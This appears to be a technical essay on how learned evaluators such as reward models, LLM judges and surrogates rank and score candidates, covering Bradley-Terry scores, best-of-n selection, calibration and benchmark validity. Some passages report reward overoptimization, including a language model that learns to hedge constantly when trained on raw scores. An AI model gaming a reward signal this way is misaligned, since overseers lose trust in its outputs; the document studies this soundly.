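# Reward models that rank well but measure badly: using, correcting and checking a learned evaluator's scores

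## What a learned evaluator's score means

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a candidate, such as a chatbot's answer, a proof, a computer program or the design of a molecule. People use evaluators because the judgement they care about is slow or expensive. An expert reads one answer at a time and a laboratory test costs money, whereas an evaluator can score thousands of candidates quickly. People usually then generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

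An evaluator can be right in three ways. It can rank typical candidates correctly. It can also rank the few best candidates correctly, which is harder and matters more to anyone who keeps only the top one. Finally, its scores can have the right absolute level, so that a candidate that scores 7 is as good as a 7 should be. Being right in one of these ways doesn't guarantee the others, and the most common way of training reward models optimizes only for order.

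### The evaluators and the setting

The standard evaluator in work on language models is the reward model. Engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on human choices between pairs of answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls these models discriminative and contrasts them with generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted, without special training, to grade an answer or choose between two. A learned verifier estimates whether a solution is correct. In engineering and biology, a learned evaluator is usually called a surrogate, and it predicts the result of an experiment or simulation.

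In each case, the evaluator takes a prompt x and a pool of candidates y₁ to yₙ, and gives each candidate a score r(x, yᵢ). The score is a proxy for the candidate's true quality. Measuring true quality requires a true evaluation, such as an expert label, a hidden test or an experiment, and most candidates never get one.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n. A language model draws n answers to the prompt independently, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact chance that a particular answer y wins, assuming no two different answers have the same score. It is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that an ordinary draw scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Both probabilities depend only on how the evaluator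 ranks the answers, so doubling or cubing every score leaves the winner unchanged. With n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of ordinary answers, as the evaluator ranks them, about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), whatever the scores are.

A second measure of how hard someone has searched is the KL divergence. It compares the probability that selection returns an answer with the probability that the language model would have written it anyway. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the answers that selection returns, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, many papers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1000. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. Their counterexample has only two possible answers, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-n soon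 returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every answer is very improbable, as long passages of text usually are. The divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from ordinary samples, not whether the output has improved.

### Why comparisons fix order and not level

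Most reward models learn from comparisons. A labeller sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better answer. To turn such choices into scores, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two strengths. For answers y and y′ to the prompt x:

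P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt is added to every score on that prompt, the gap between two responses becomes (r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels. The predicted preferences and the training loss therefore stay the same. More data of the same kind can't determine the level of the scores, because c(x) cancels in every comparison. Statisticians say that the level is not identifiable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point for one constant added to all scores, and *Helping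 or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 4.1 and 2.0, and two answers to another prompt −3.0 and −5.1. The gap is 2.1 both times, so both pairs of scores predict that labellers will prefer the first answer 89% of the time. The higher scores on the first prompt don't show that its answers are better. The training data would look the same even if the first prompt were a hard medical question that both answers get wrong and the second an easy request that both handle well.

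This mattered little to the original users of reward models, who used them for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains a language model to earn high scores while a penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal model. The optimal model weights each answer by its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one.

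The missing level caused trouble once researchers began to combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum of several models' scores, in the hope that one model's mistakes would show up as disagreement. But if one model scores two answers 4.1 and 2.0 and another scores them −3.0 and −5.1, both score the first answer 2.1 higher, yet the minimum always comes from the second model and the first model has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as toxicity or factuality annotations, don't have this problem, because each label refers to one answer rather than to the gap between two.

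Some theorists hold that a reward model only has to get the order right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this requirement order consistency: for any two prompt-and-answer pairs, the difference in score must have the same sign as the difference in true quality. Equivalently, the score must be an increasing function of true quality. Order consistency is enough for best-of-n, which picks the same winner under any such function. The paper also shows that an ordinary classifier can replace a Bradley-Terry model.

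They also prove that if a model's ordering matches the labellers' noisy choices often enough, and the labellers are reliable on most pairs, then the ordering matches true quality with high probability. These conditions imply that the model matches more than 85% of the labels, whereas the comparison-based reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested matched between 66% and 80% of held-out human choices on summaries and dialogue. So the theorem gives a reason to aim for agreement with labellers, but its guarantee doesn't cover models like those. Order consistency also applies to pairs of answers to different prompts, which same-prompt comparisons can't establish.

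### What a difference in scores means

For two answers to the same prompt, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that labellers will prefer the first. A gap of 2.1 means odds of about 8 to 1. Sun and colleagues give assumptions under which this reading is right: each answer has a fixed true value, each labeller perceives that value with some personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases on the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. Under those assumptions, the unit of the score is the amount by which labellers disagree.

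A gap in this unit reflects how consistently labellers prefer one response, so it can be large when the difference in quality is small. If two long essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every careful labeller will choose the clean one, so the fitted gap should be large. Two very different essays that split opinion evenly should get a gap near zero. The number also depends on the assumed shape of the bias. If the bias differences follow a standard normal curve, as in the older Thurstone model, the same 89% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.2 instead of 2.1.

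In practice the gaps are less certain than the formula suggests, because reward-model data rarely includes two judgments of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this data, where each answer is typically compared with one other answer once, with the public arena that ranks chatbots, where 130 models played more than 26,000 matches each on average. A single choice can't show 8-to-1 odds, so the network has to infer the odds from choices about other, similar answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the underlying problem with somebody who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices don't reveal which preference is stronger. The paper's method adds evidence about strength, such as how quickly a labeller answered, and compares it only within groups where it means roughly the same thing, such as the answers of a single labeller.

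Large score gaps are the least certain. Moving a predicted preference from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7. A small error in predicting a nearly unanimous preference therefore becomes a large error in the score. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

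The number of conventions needed to fix the scores depends on which items are compared with each other. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) considers a single set of items, so it is enough to require that the scores sum to zero. In reward-model data, answers to one prompt are compared only with other answers to that prompt, so each prompt needs its own convention. The data resemble the results of thousands of football leagues whose teams never play outside their own league, where the tables can't show whether the champion of one league would beat the champion of another.

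Because a reward model is a single network, its per-prompt constants aren't entirely random, and similar prompts tend to get similar ones. But the constants come from the network's initial weights, its architecture and the details of training, and labellers never judged them. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found that the median score varied widely across 100 prompts even with the same evaluator. Part of that variation may be real, since some prompts are harder than others, but we can't tell which part from the scores alone.

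Sun and colleagues suggest asking labellers to compare answers to different prompts, which would put the scores for all prompts on one scale. They argue that this would also make the labels more accurate, because two random answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. In their worked example, labellers get 67% of pairs right when quality varies little within a prompt and 84% when its variance is ten times larger. Comparisons across prompts produce wider gaps on average. The proof assumes that a labeller's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap. I doubt that this holds for people, because choosing between two sonnets is a different task from choosing between a sonnet and an explanation of tax law. Even if it does hold, the shared scale would still have an arbitrary zero point, and its unit would still depend on how much labellers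 disagree.

### What score-centring does

Many training recipes include a term that keeps scores near zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier work that shifted the scores to average zero on every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. They did this to make their ensembles work, and the penalty suits that purpose because it makes every member follow the same convention of centring scores near zero.

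Centring is still only a convention. It turns both pairs from the earlier example into 1.05 and −1.05. If one prompt had two excellent answers and the other had two bad ones, centring tends to hide that difference. The scores stop drifting and look comparable, but zero now means the midpoint between the two answers that happened to be in the training pair, and nobody has checked how good that midpoint is.

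Centring can make an evaluator better at picking the best answer, even though adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on mathematical web pages, treating the true continuation of a passage as the chosen answer and continuations from other passages as rejected ones. They then ran best-of-n on grade-school maths problems with and without centring. Selecting with the centred model improved accuracy by 5.4 points over the untrained evaluator (their text gives 5.2), compared with 2.8 points for the uncentred model. The uncentred model's accuracy peaked at small n and fell below that of random choice at larger n.

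The form of the penalty probably explains this. Fan and colleagues penalise the square of each score separately, and for a pair with scores a and b, a² + b² equals half of (a + b)² plus half of (a − b)². The first part is centring in the narrow sense. The second part shrinks the gap between the scores, which discourages the model from becoming very confident because of noisy labels. Fan and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from having fewer abnormally high scores, which best-of-n would otherwise select. Their best-of-n comparison covers only one set of maths problems and one language model, so it's weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that a term added to control the level of scores can also affect their order.

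### Grades from LLM judges

An LLM judge asked for a grade from 1 to 10 returns a score with no free constant, but the request only names the scale. It doesn't guarantee that the judge's 7 means the same as a human grader's 7 or another judge's.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on the 0–1000 scale of the country's ENEM exam. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, so by the usual test they were about equally good, though none was very good. Yet the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Correlation can't detect this difference, because adding 200 points to every grade leaves it unchanged. Replacing a judge with a newer version moved the grades by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated grades from the same judge made them steadier but no more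 accurate. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its human grades came from essay-correction websites that publish little information about their graders. The 219-point gap doesn't depend on those human grades, however, because it compares the judges with each other.

A learned evaluator's scores can be off by an amount that varies across the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that judges compress the scale relative to human labels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that grades cluster near the top, with the answers people chose often scoring above 8 out of 10 and the answers they rejected only slightly lower. This clustering eventually harms the ranking too, because it produces ties. On a 1–5 scale, one version of Llama 70B gave the chosen answer a strictly higher grade only 50.1% of the time.

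The opposite distortion also occurs. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared source code reconstructed from a compiled program before and after a language model tidied it. A judge and a human rater ranked the versions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the tidied code. But the judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human did, a difference that checking only the rankings would have missed. With 20 pairs and a single rater, we can't tell which of them was wrong.

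*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that absolute agreement between humans and LLM judges shifted substantially with the grading scale and was highest on a 0–5 scale. Absolute agreement counts a constant offset between the two sets of grades as disagreement. If the grades measured quality in a fixed unit, the choice of scale should have made little difference.

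### Which decisions need order and which need level

Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the scores. A quick test is whether their decision would change if a different constant were added to the scores for each prompt.

| Decision | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of several answers to one prompt | Order, above all near the top | The constant leaves the winner in place |
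| Train a model on the scores with a KL penalty | Gaps within each prompt | The constant cancels in the optimal model |
| Compare two systems' average scores on the same prompts | Gaps in a consistent unit | Each prompt's constant cancels in the subtraction |
| Choose between a gamble and a safe option | Gaps that match gaps in true quality | The possible gain has to justify the possible loss |
| Accept every answer above a fixed threshold | Level | The constant decides which answers pass |
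| Stop searching once an answer is good enough | Level | "Good enough" is a claim about one answer, not a gap |
| Find the prompts with the worst answers | Level | The constants can reorder the prompts |
| Report how good a system's answers are on average | Level | The average includes the constants |

The decisions in the lower half of the table are routine, and people often make them with scores that support only the decisions in the upper half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* notes that the acceptance threshold in particular is hard to set with Bradley-Terry scores. Calibrating against a sample of true evaluations can give the scores an absolute level, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high, because selection favours candidates whose errors raise their scores.

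Deciding when to stop drawing answers depends partly on just the gaps between scores. Kalayci and colleagues treat each new answer as a box that carries a penalty to open. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to keep drawing until the highest score so far passes a cut-off τ, set so that the expected gain over τ from one more draw equals the penalty. Adding a constant to every score shifts τ by the same amount, so the rule stops at the same point. However, the penalty and the scores must share a unit, and a single cut-off for all prompts fails because scores vary so much from one prompt to the next.

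To get round this, they estimate the score that the top 1% of the language model's answers to each prompt would reach, and measure how far each answer falls below it, so the constant cancels again. Across 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, this method matched the reward-model scores of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers. It's a sensible way to save computation, but passing shows only that an answer scores well compared with the same model's other answers. If the model gets every answer to a prompt wrong, any answer that passes is wrong too.

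## Testing whether the evaluator ranks your candidates correctly

Before relying on an evaluator for best-of-n, it is worth checking that it puts the candidates in the right order. A published accuracy figure doesn't settle this, because it comes from somebody else's prompts and answers. A direct test takes perhaps a few hundred true evaluations and goes like this:

1. Draw candidates from the generator that will be used, with the same settings and the same kind of prompts. Draw several per prompt, say ten.
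2. Get a true evaluation of each candidate from someone who hasn't seen the scores.
3. Compute pairwise accuracy and rank correlation separately for each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. For some prompts, draw a much larger pool, say 200 candidates, score them all, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the ten with the highest scores.

Step 3 analyzes each prompt's answers separately because mixing prompts can make a useless evaluator look good. Suppose an evaluator gives high scores to all answers to easy prompts and low scores to all answers to hard ones, but ranks the answers to any one prompt at random. If answers to easy prompts are better, scores and quality will correlate well across the whole dataset. Yet best-of-n with this evaluator is no better than picking an answer at random.

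Step 4 has to select candidates by their score, not their true quality, because a test restricted to truly good candidates would leave out all the dangerous ones, which are bad candidates with high scores. Accuracy usually falls in this step. Part of the drop doesn't indicate a flaw in the evaluator, because the top-scored candidates tend to be close in quality, which makes the pairs harder to rank and the labels noisier. But if accuracy among the top ten is around 50%, the evaluator is good enough to find the top ten but ranks the candidates within it no better than chance.

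Ten candidates give 45 pairs, but the pairs share candidates and so carry much less information than 45 independent comparisons. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, not pairs.

### What the usual measures hide

Pairwise accuracy is the share of candidate pairs with unequal true quality in which the better candidate has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so it carries the same information on a different scale. Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the candidates' ranks by score and their ranks by true quality, so one candidate 50 places out of position lowers it far more than 50 candidates that are each one place out.

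All three average over the whole pool, while best-of-n uses only the top. Take 100 candidates that an evaluator orders perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so pairwise accuracy is 98%, Kendall's correlation is 0.96 and Spearman's is 0.94. Best-of-n returns the worst candidate in the pool. An evaluator that shuffled the top ten at random and got everything else right would have an accuracy of about 99.5%. (The section on how many candidates to search describes an actual evaluator with 98% accuracy that fails under search.)

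Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. Swapping two answers of nearly equal quality counts as much as swapping an excellent answer and a useless one. It helps to report regret as well, which is the true quality of the best candidate in the pool minus that of the candidate the evaluator ranks first.

### The exact condition for safe selection

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026), a preprint on surrogates in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, gives the condition for small regret. An evaluator's selections are within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if it never ranks one candidate above another whose true value is more than ε higher.

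If the evaluator inverts two candidates that differ by more than ε, the regret on the pool containing just those two is above ε. Conversely, if the regret on some pool is above ε, the winner and the best candidate in that pool differ by more than ε, and the evaluator has put them in the wrong order. Inversions between candidates within ε of each other never matter, and neither does the level of the scores.

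No sample can establish that an evaluator never makes a particular mistake, so in practice people estimate how often it does. Random pairs are a poor way to do this. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers are excellent, 1% are good and the rest are mediocre, and the evaluator's only mistake is to rank good answers above excellent ones. Only one random pair in 5,000 exposes the mistake, and the evaluator's accuracy on pairs of unequal quality is 99.5%. But a pool of 100 answers has a 40% chance of containing both good and excellent ones, and then the evaluator picks a good one. Ma and Zhao prove that the error that random pairs can miss grows with the square of the pool size. If each test instead compares a fresh candidate with the winner of a separate pool, the error it can miss grows only in proportion to pool size. The section on checking the winners describes this second test.

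Engineers more often judge a surrogate by R², which compares its squared prediction errors with those from always predicting the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the average, and there is no lower limit. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can select the worst possible candidate, and one with an arbitrarily negative R² can select the best.

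A surrogate with a high R² can still pick the worst candidate. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate predicts all of them exactly, except that it predicts 1.01 for the worst. R² is 0.988, and the worst candidate ranks first. With a million candidates, R² rises to 0.99999 and the worst one still ranks first. If the surrogate had instead predicted −1.01 for the worst candidate, R² would be the same 0.988, but the best candidate would rank first. The choice therefore depends on the direction of an error and which candidate it affects, and R² doesn't measure either. A surrogate can also rank every candidate correctly with a very low R². Adding 10 to every correct prediction lowers R² to about −1,200 without changing the order. The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores have the same effect.

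These cases are constructed, and real surrogates with a high R² often select well. But across 432 fitted surrogates, Ma and Zhao found that R² tracked regret less closely than their audit of winners did, and on one task it hardly tracked regret at all.

### Ranking well without predicting well

*Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models* (Habtemariam and Lee, 2026) reports a surrogate that seems to have helped despite a very poor R². An agent-based model simulates many interacting agents, such as traders in a market. Researchers fit it by searching for parameter values that make its output resemble observed data. (The paper calls this calibration, which is different from calibrating scores.) Testing each set of values requires a slow simulation, so in every round the search proposed 50 sets, the surrogate ranked them, and the simulator ran only the better-ranked half. The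 results were then added to the surrogate's training data. This screening cut the number of simulations from 2,500 to 1,275.

On a market model with four unknown parameters, a linear surrogate ended with an R² of −2.94, much worse than always predicting the average, while a neural network ended at 0.26. Yet the search recovered the parameters about equally well with either one. The average error was 0.2543 with the linear surrogate and 0.2286 with the neural network, against 0.421 for the same search algorithm without a surrogate. Habtemariam and Lee attribute this to the search using the surrogate only to rank candidates. On a second model, of economic growth, a linear surrogate had a higher R² than a neural network (0.90 against 0.82) but led to about twice the parameter error.

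The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only five runs per configuration, and the errors varied between runs by far more than the difference between the two surrogates. The screening is also easy to pass, since a random ranking would keep the best candidate in the better half 50% of the time. And when a genetic algorithm ran the search on the market model, every surrogate gave a larger average error than no surrogate, with the linear one significantly worse. So a surrogate with a bad R² can still rank candidates usefully, but the bad R² isn't evidence that it does.

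Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured ranking directly in *GPU Forecasters*. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and finding a fast one usually means compiling and timing thousands of candidates. In the study, language models read each candidate's code and forecast its speedup over a reference version by assigning probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. The candidate's score is the expected speedup under those probabilities.

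Their measure of ranking suits anyone who can test a shortlist. They take the top-scored 1% of candidates, find the fastest kernel among them, and divide its speedup by that of the fastest kernel in the full set. They repeat this for the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% and average the results. The table gives this figure for 480 kernels next to two measures of level. Confidence error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its chosen range and how often that range is right. Forecast error is the average distance between predicted and measured speedup, in multiples of the reference speed.

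| Model | Speedup recovered | Confidence error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93.1% | 0.624 | 0.421 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.9% | 0.479 | 0.632 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 79.9% | 0.401 | 0.805 |

Models that ranked better had less trustworthy stated confidence but more accurate speedup forecasts. So an evaluator that ranks well can produce unreliable values for one kind of number but not for another. Khan and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward for well-judged probabilities. Speedup recovered rose by 2.1 points and confidence error fell by 0.106, but forecast error rose by 0.130. The 2.1-point rise is smaller than the untrained model's variation between repeats, so it may be noise.

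They also used the trained surrogate in a real search. It ranked four times as many candidates as the ordinary search considered, and the GPU timed only the top-ranked quarter, so both searches made the same number of measurements. The search with the surrogate found a faster kernel on three of six tasks and an equally fast one on a fourth. Its kernels were 5% and 7% slower on the other two, where both searches had found nearly their best kernel within the first few steps. This was an easy use of the surrogate, because it only had to place a fast kernel in the top quarter, which the GPU then timed. Someone who keeps the top-scored candidate without measuring it needs a much better ranking.

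### False distinctions between equally good answers

Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a reward model will nearly always give them different scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They replace the single accuracy figure with two probabilities, both of which treat a score gap of at most t as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the chance that r(a) > r(b) + t when a is better than b.
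- Specificity is the chance that r(a) and r(b) differ by no more than t when a and b are equally good.

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are right, since the doubles champions count too. The reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, but −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score is lower than the −18.8 given to Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, has 58.3% and 18.7% with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale. Both models apparently give higher scores to more famous champions.

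An evaluator can have perfect discriminative ability and zero specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds s to the score, and errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. Scores from different levels never overlap, so every better answer scores higher, but no two equally good answers tie. Treating scores within a fraction k of s as tied raises specificity to k(2 − k) but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring levels to 1 − k²/2. Their average is highest, at 5/6, when k is 2/3. If there are only two levels, a single cut-off midway between them brings both measures to 100%. Sorting answers into groups can therefore work better than any tolerance for ties, if the right cut-offs are known.

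Viswanathan and colleagues use the reward model's own uncertainty to decide which answers to group together. They score each answer four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units, and use the spread of those scores as the answer's margin of error. They use these margins to compute the probability that the scores of each pair of answers differ by less than a set amount. They then group answers so that this probability is high for every pair within a group, and replace each answer's score with the rank of its group (1, 2, 3 and so on). They chose the settings using thirteen handwritten prompts. The method needs no retraining and adds about 15% to the running time of reinforcement learning.

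They tested it on the part of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, where prompts can have several correct answers. The table gives percentages before and after grouping. The last column gives accuracy as the benchmark defines it, which is the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct above all wrong |
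|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Grouping raised specificity for all four models, but it also tied many wrong answers with correct ones. For someone selecting a single answer, the gain isn't worth the ties. Under Ma and Zhao's condition, ranking one of two equally good answers above the other does no harm, because either will do, but failing to separate a right answer from a wrong one can do a lot of harm.

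The balance is different in training, because a language model that gets thousands of updates can learn whatever separates equally good answers in the reward model's scores. Viswanathan and colleagues showed this by training a reward model mostly on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In the other 10% or 20% of pairs, both answers were equally correct, and the "better" one used hedging words such as "possibly". With 20% of such pairs, a language model trained on the raw scores learned to hedge constantly, and its answers became less correct as training went on. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved correctness.

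The results are less clear with four existing reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on raw and on grouped scores and compared the two in 24 settings. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in ten settings, and they report none in which it was significantly worse. That last claim depends on large error bars. In one setting, grouping lowered maths accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4%, and the drop isn't significant only because one of the three runs collapsed and the standard deviation was 28 points. Some of the gains only made up for accuracy lost in training on raw scores. With ArmoRM and the stronger KL penalty, grouping raised maths accuracy from 20.8% to 45.1%, but the model had scored 47.2% before any training.

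These results are relevant to a disagreement about what makes a reward model useful for training. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, Razin and colleagues (2025) proposed that a reward model must be accurate and also give rewards that vary a lot between answers. This is plausible because many training methods reward an answer for beating the average of its batch, so nearly equal scores leave little to learn from. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that it matters where the variance comes from. In the Wimbledon example, about 82% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores is among answers of equal quality, and a language model trained on those scores would mostly learn to name the more famous players. The two positions are compatible, because training needs variance between good and bad answers, and you can't tell from the total variance how much of it is of that kind.

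### How well benchmark accuracy predicts results

The best reward models agree with the annotated preferences 94% of the time on the original RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, according to Viswanathan and colleagues. Prompts with several correct answers contribute only a sixteenth of the RewardBench 2 average, so a model can score very well overall while making many false distinctions between correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues also cite several studies, including the RewardBench 2 paper, as evidence that benchmark scores may poorly predict how well a reward model works in training.

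Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely an evaluator's accuracy tracks the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model's scores in turn as the true quality of every answer and used the other nine models as evaluators, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the evaluator's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the attainable improvement that a language model achieved when optimized against that evaluator. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Evaluators with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

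Some scatter is to be expected, because accuracy determines the outcome only under strong assumptions. Wen and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Then selecting with an evaluator of pairwise accuracy a achieves a share sin(π(a − ½)) of the improvement from perfect selection, whatever the value of n. The share is 48% at 66% accuracy, 71% at 75%, and 95% at 90%. Many of the combinations didn't follow the expected pattern. In some, true quality fell as n grew. That can't happen with this kind of noise, because the evaluator is then equally reliable at every level of the score.

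Measuring how often a particular evaluator misorders one generator's answers still requires looking at those answers, though one finding from Wen and colleagues seems to count against testing on them. When they replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the model they were optimizing, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only slightly for PPO. But they were asking which test set best predicts the order of ten reward models that differ mainly in how noisy their training labels were, and those differences probably show up on almost any set of answers.

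Matching the prompts did matter for best-of-n. Results on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. The most informative pairs for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one. For PPO, which moves the model further, they set a very good answer against a middling one, so the top of the ranking matters more the harder someone searches. Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's correlation and Spearman's correlation worked about equally well in Wen and colleagues' tests, but expected calibration error, the same kind of measure as the confidence error in the GPU study, predicted almost nothing. For a fixed number of test answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

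Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that a test's design can determine whether it predicts anything. For 14 existing reward models, they measured how far each model's scores diverged from the true accuracy of its winners on maths problems as n grew to 1,024. They then checked how well 16 test designs predicted this divergence, using r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

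RewardBench's own maths design compares one human-written correct solution with one wrong solution from a version of GPT-4, and its r² was 0.03. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking any mathematics. When Kim and colleagues had a language model write out the human solutions step by step and took each wrong solution from a randomly chosen model, r² rose to 0.82. It reached 0.94 when they used three correct and three wrong solutions from various models and required every correct one to score above every wrong one. The result depended on variety among the wrong solutions, as r² was 0.92 with three from different models but 0.21 with three stylistic variants of the same one.

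The exact figures deserve some caution because 0.94 is the best of 16 results on only 14 reward models. The designs that best predicted the drift also weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One had an r² close to 0.9 with the drift but only 0.74 with PPO performance, where another design exceeded 0.83. The large differences between designs are stronger evidence, and they suggest using several right and several wrong answers per prompt, similar in length and style.

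Kim and colleagues also tested nine reward models on code and safety. On safety prompts, the reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench, another public benchmark, tended to pick worse answers in best-of-16. This negative correlation was strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain because a language model judged the answers.

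## Turning scores into estimates of absolute quality

To decide whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient, or to report what share of a system's answers are correct, the user has to convert scores into units of true quality. People call this conversion calibration, but they also use the word for a different property of reward models, and it's easy to mistake good results on that property for evidence about quality.

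### Two meanings of calibration

A reward model has preference calibration if people prefer answers as often as it predicts. Among pairs where it gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that answer 80% of the time. An evaluator has level calibration if its scores match the quality of individual candidates. Answers that score 7 should have an average true quality of 7, and if the score is a probability of being correct, 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on recommender systems uses "calibration" to mean matching scores to how much a user likes each item, whereas the paper itself matches the predicted probabilities of rankings to how often those rankings occur.

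Calibrating a reward model's predicted preferences doesn't calibrate its absolute scores. The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so they can be perfectly calibrated even if every score on that prompt is 5 points too high.

An evaluator can have both kinds of calibration and still produce a useless ranking. If it gives every answer the overall average quality, its level calibration is perfect. For every pair, it predicts a 50% chance that the first answer is better, which is also calibrated if the answers come in random order.

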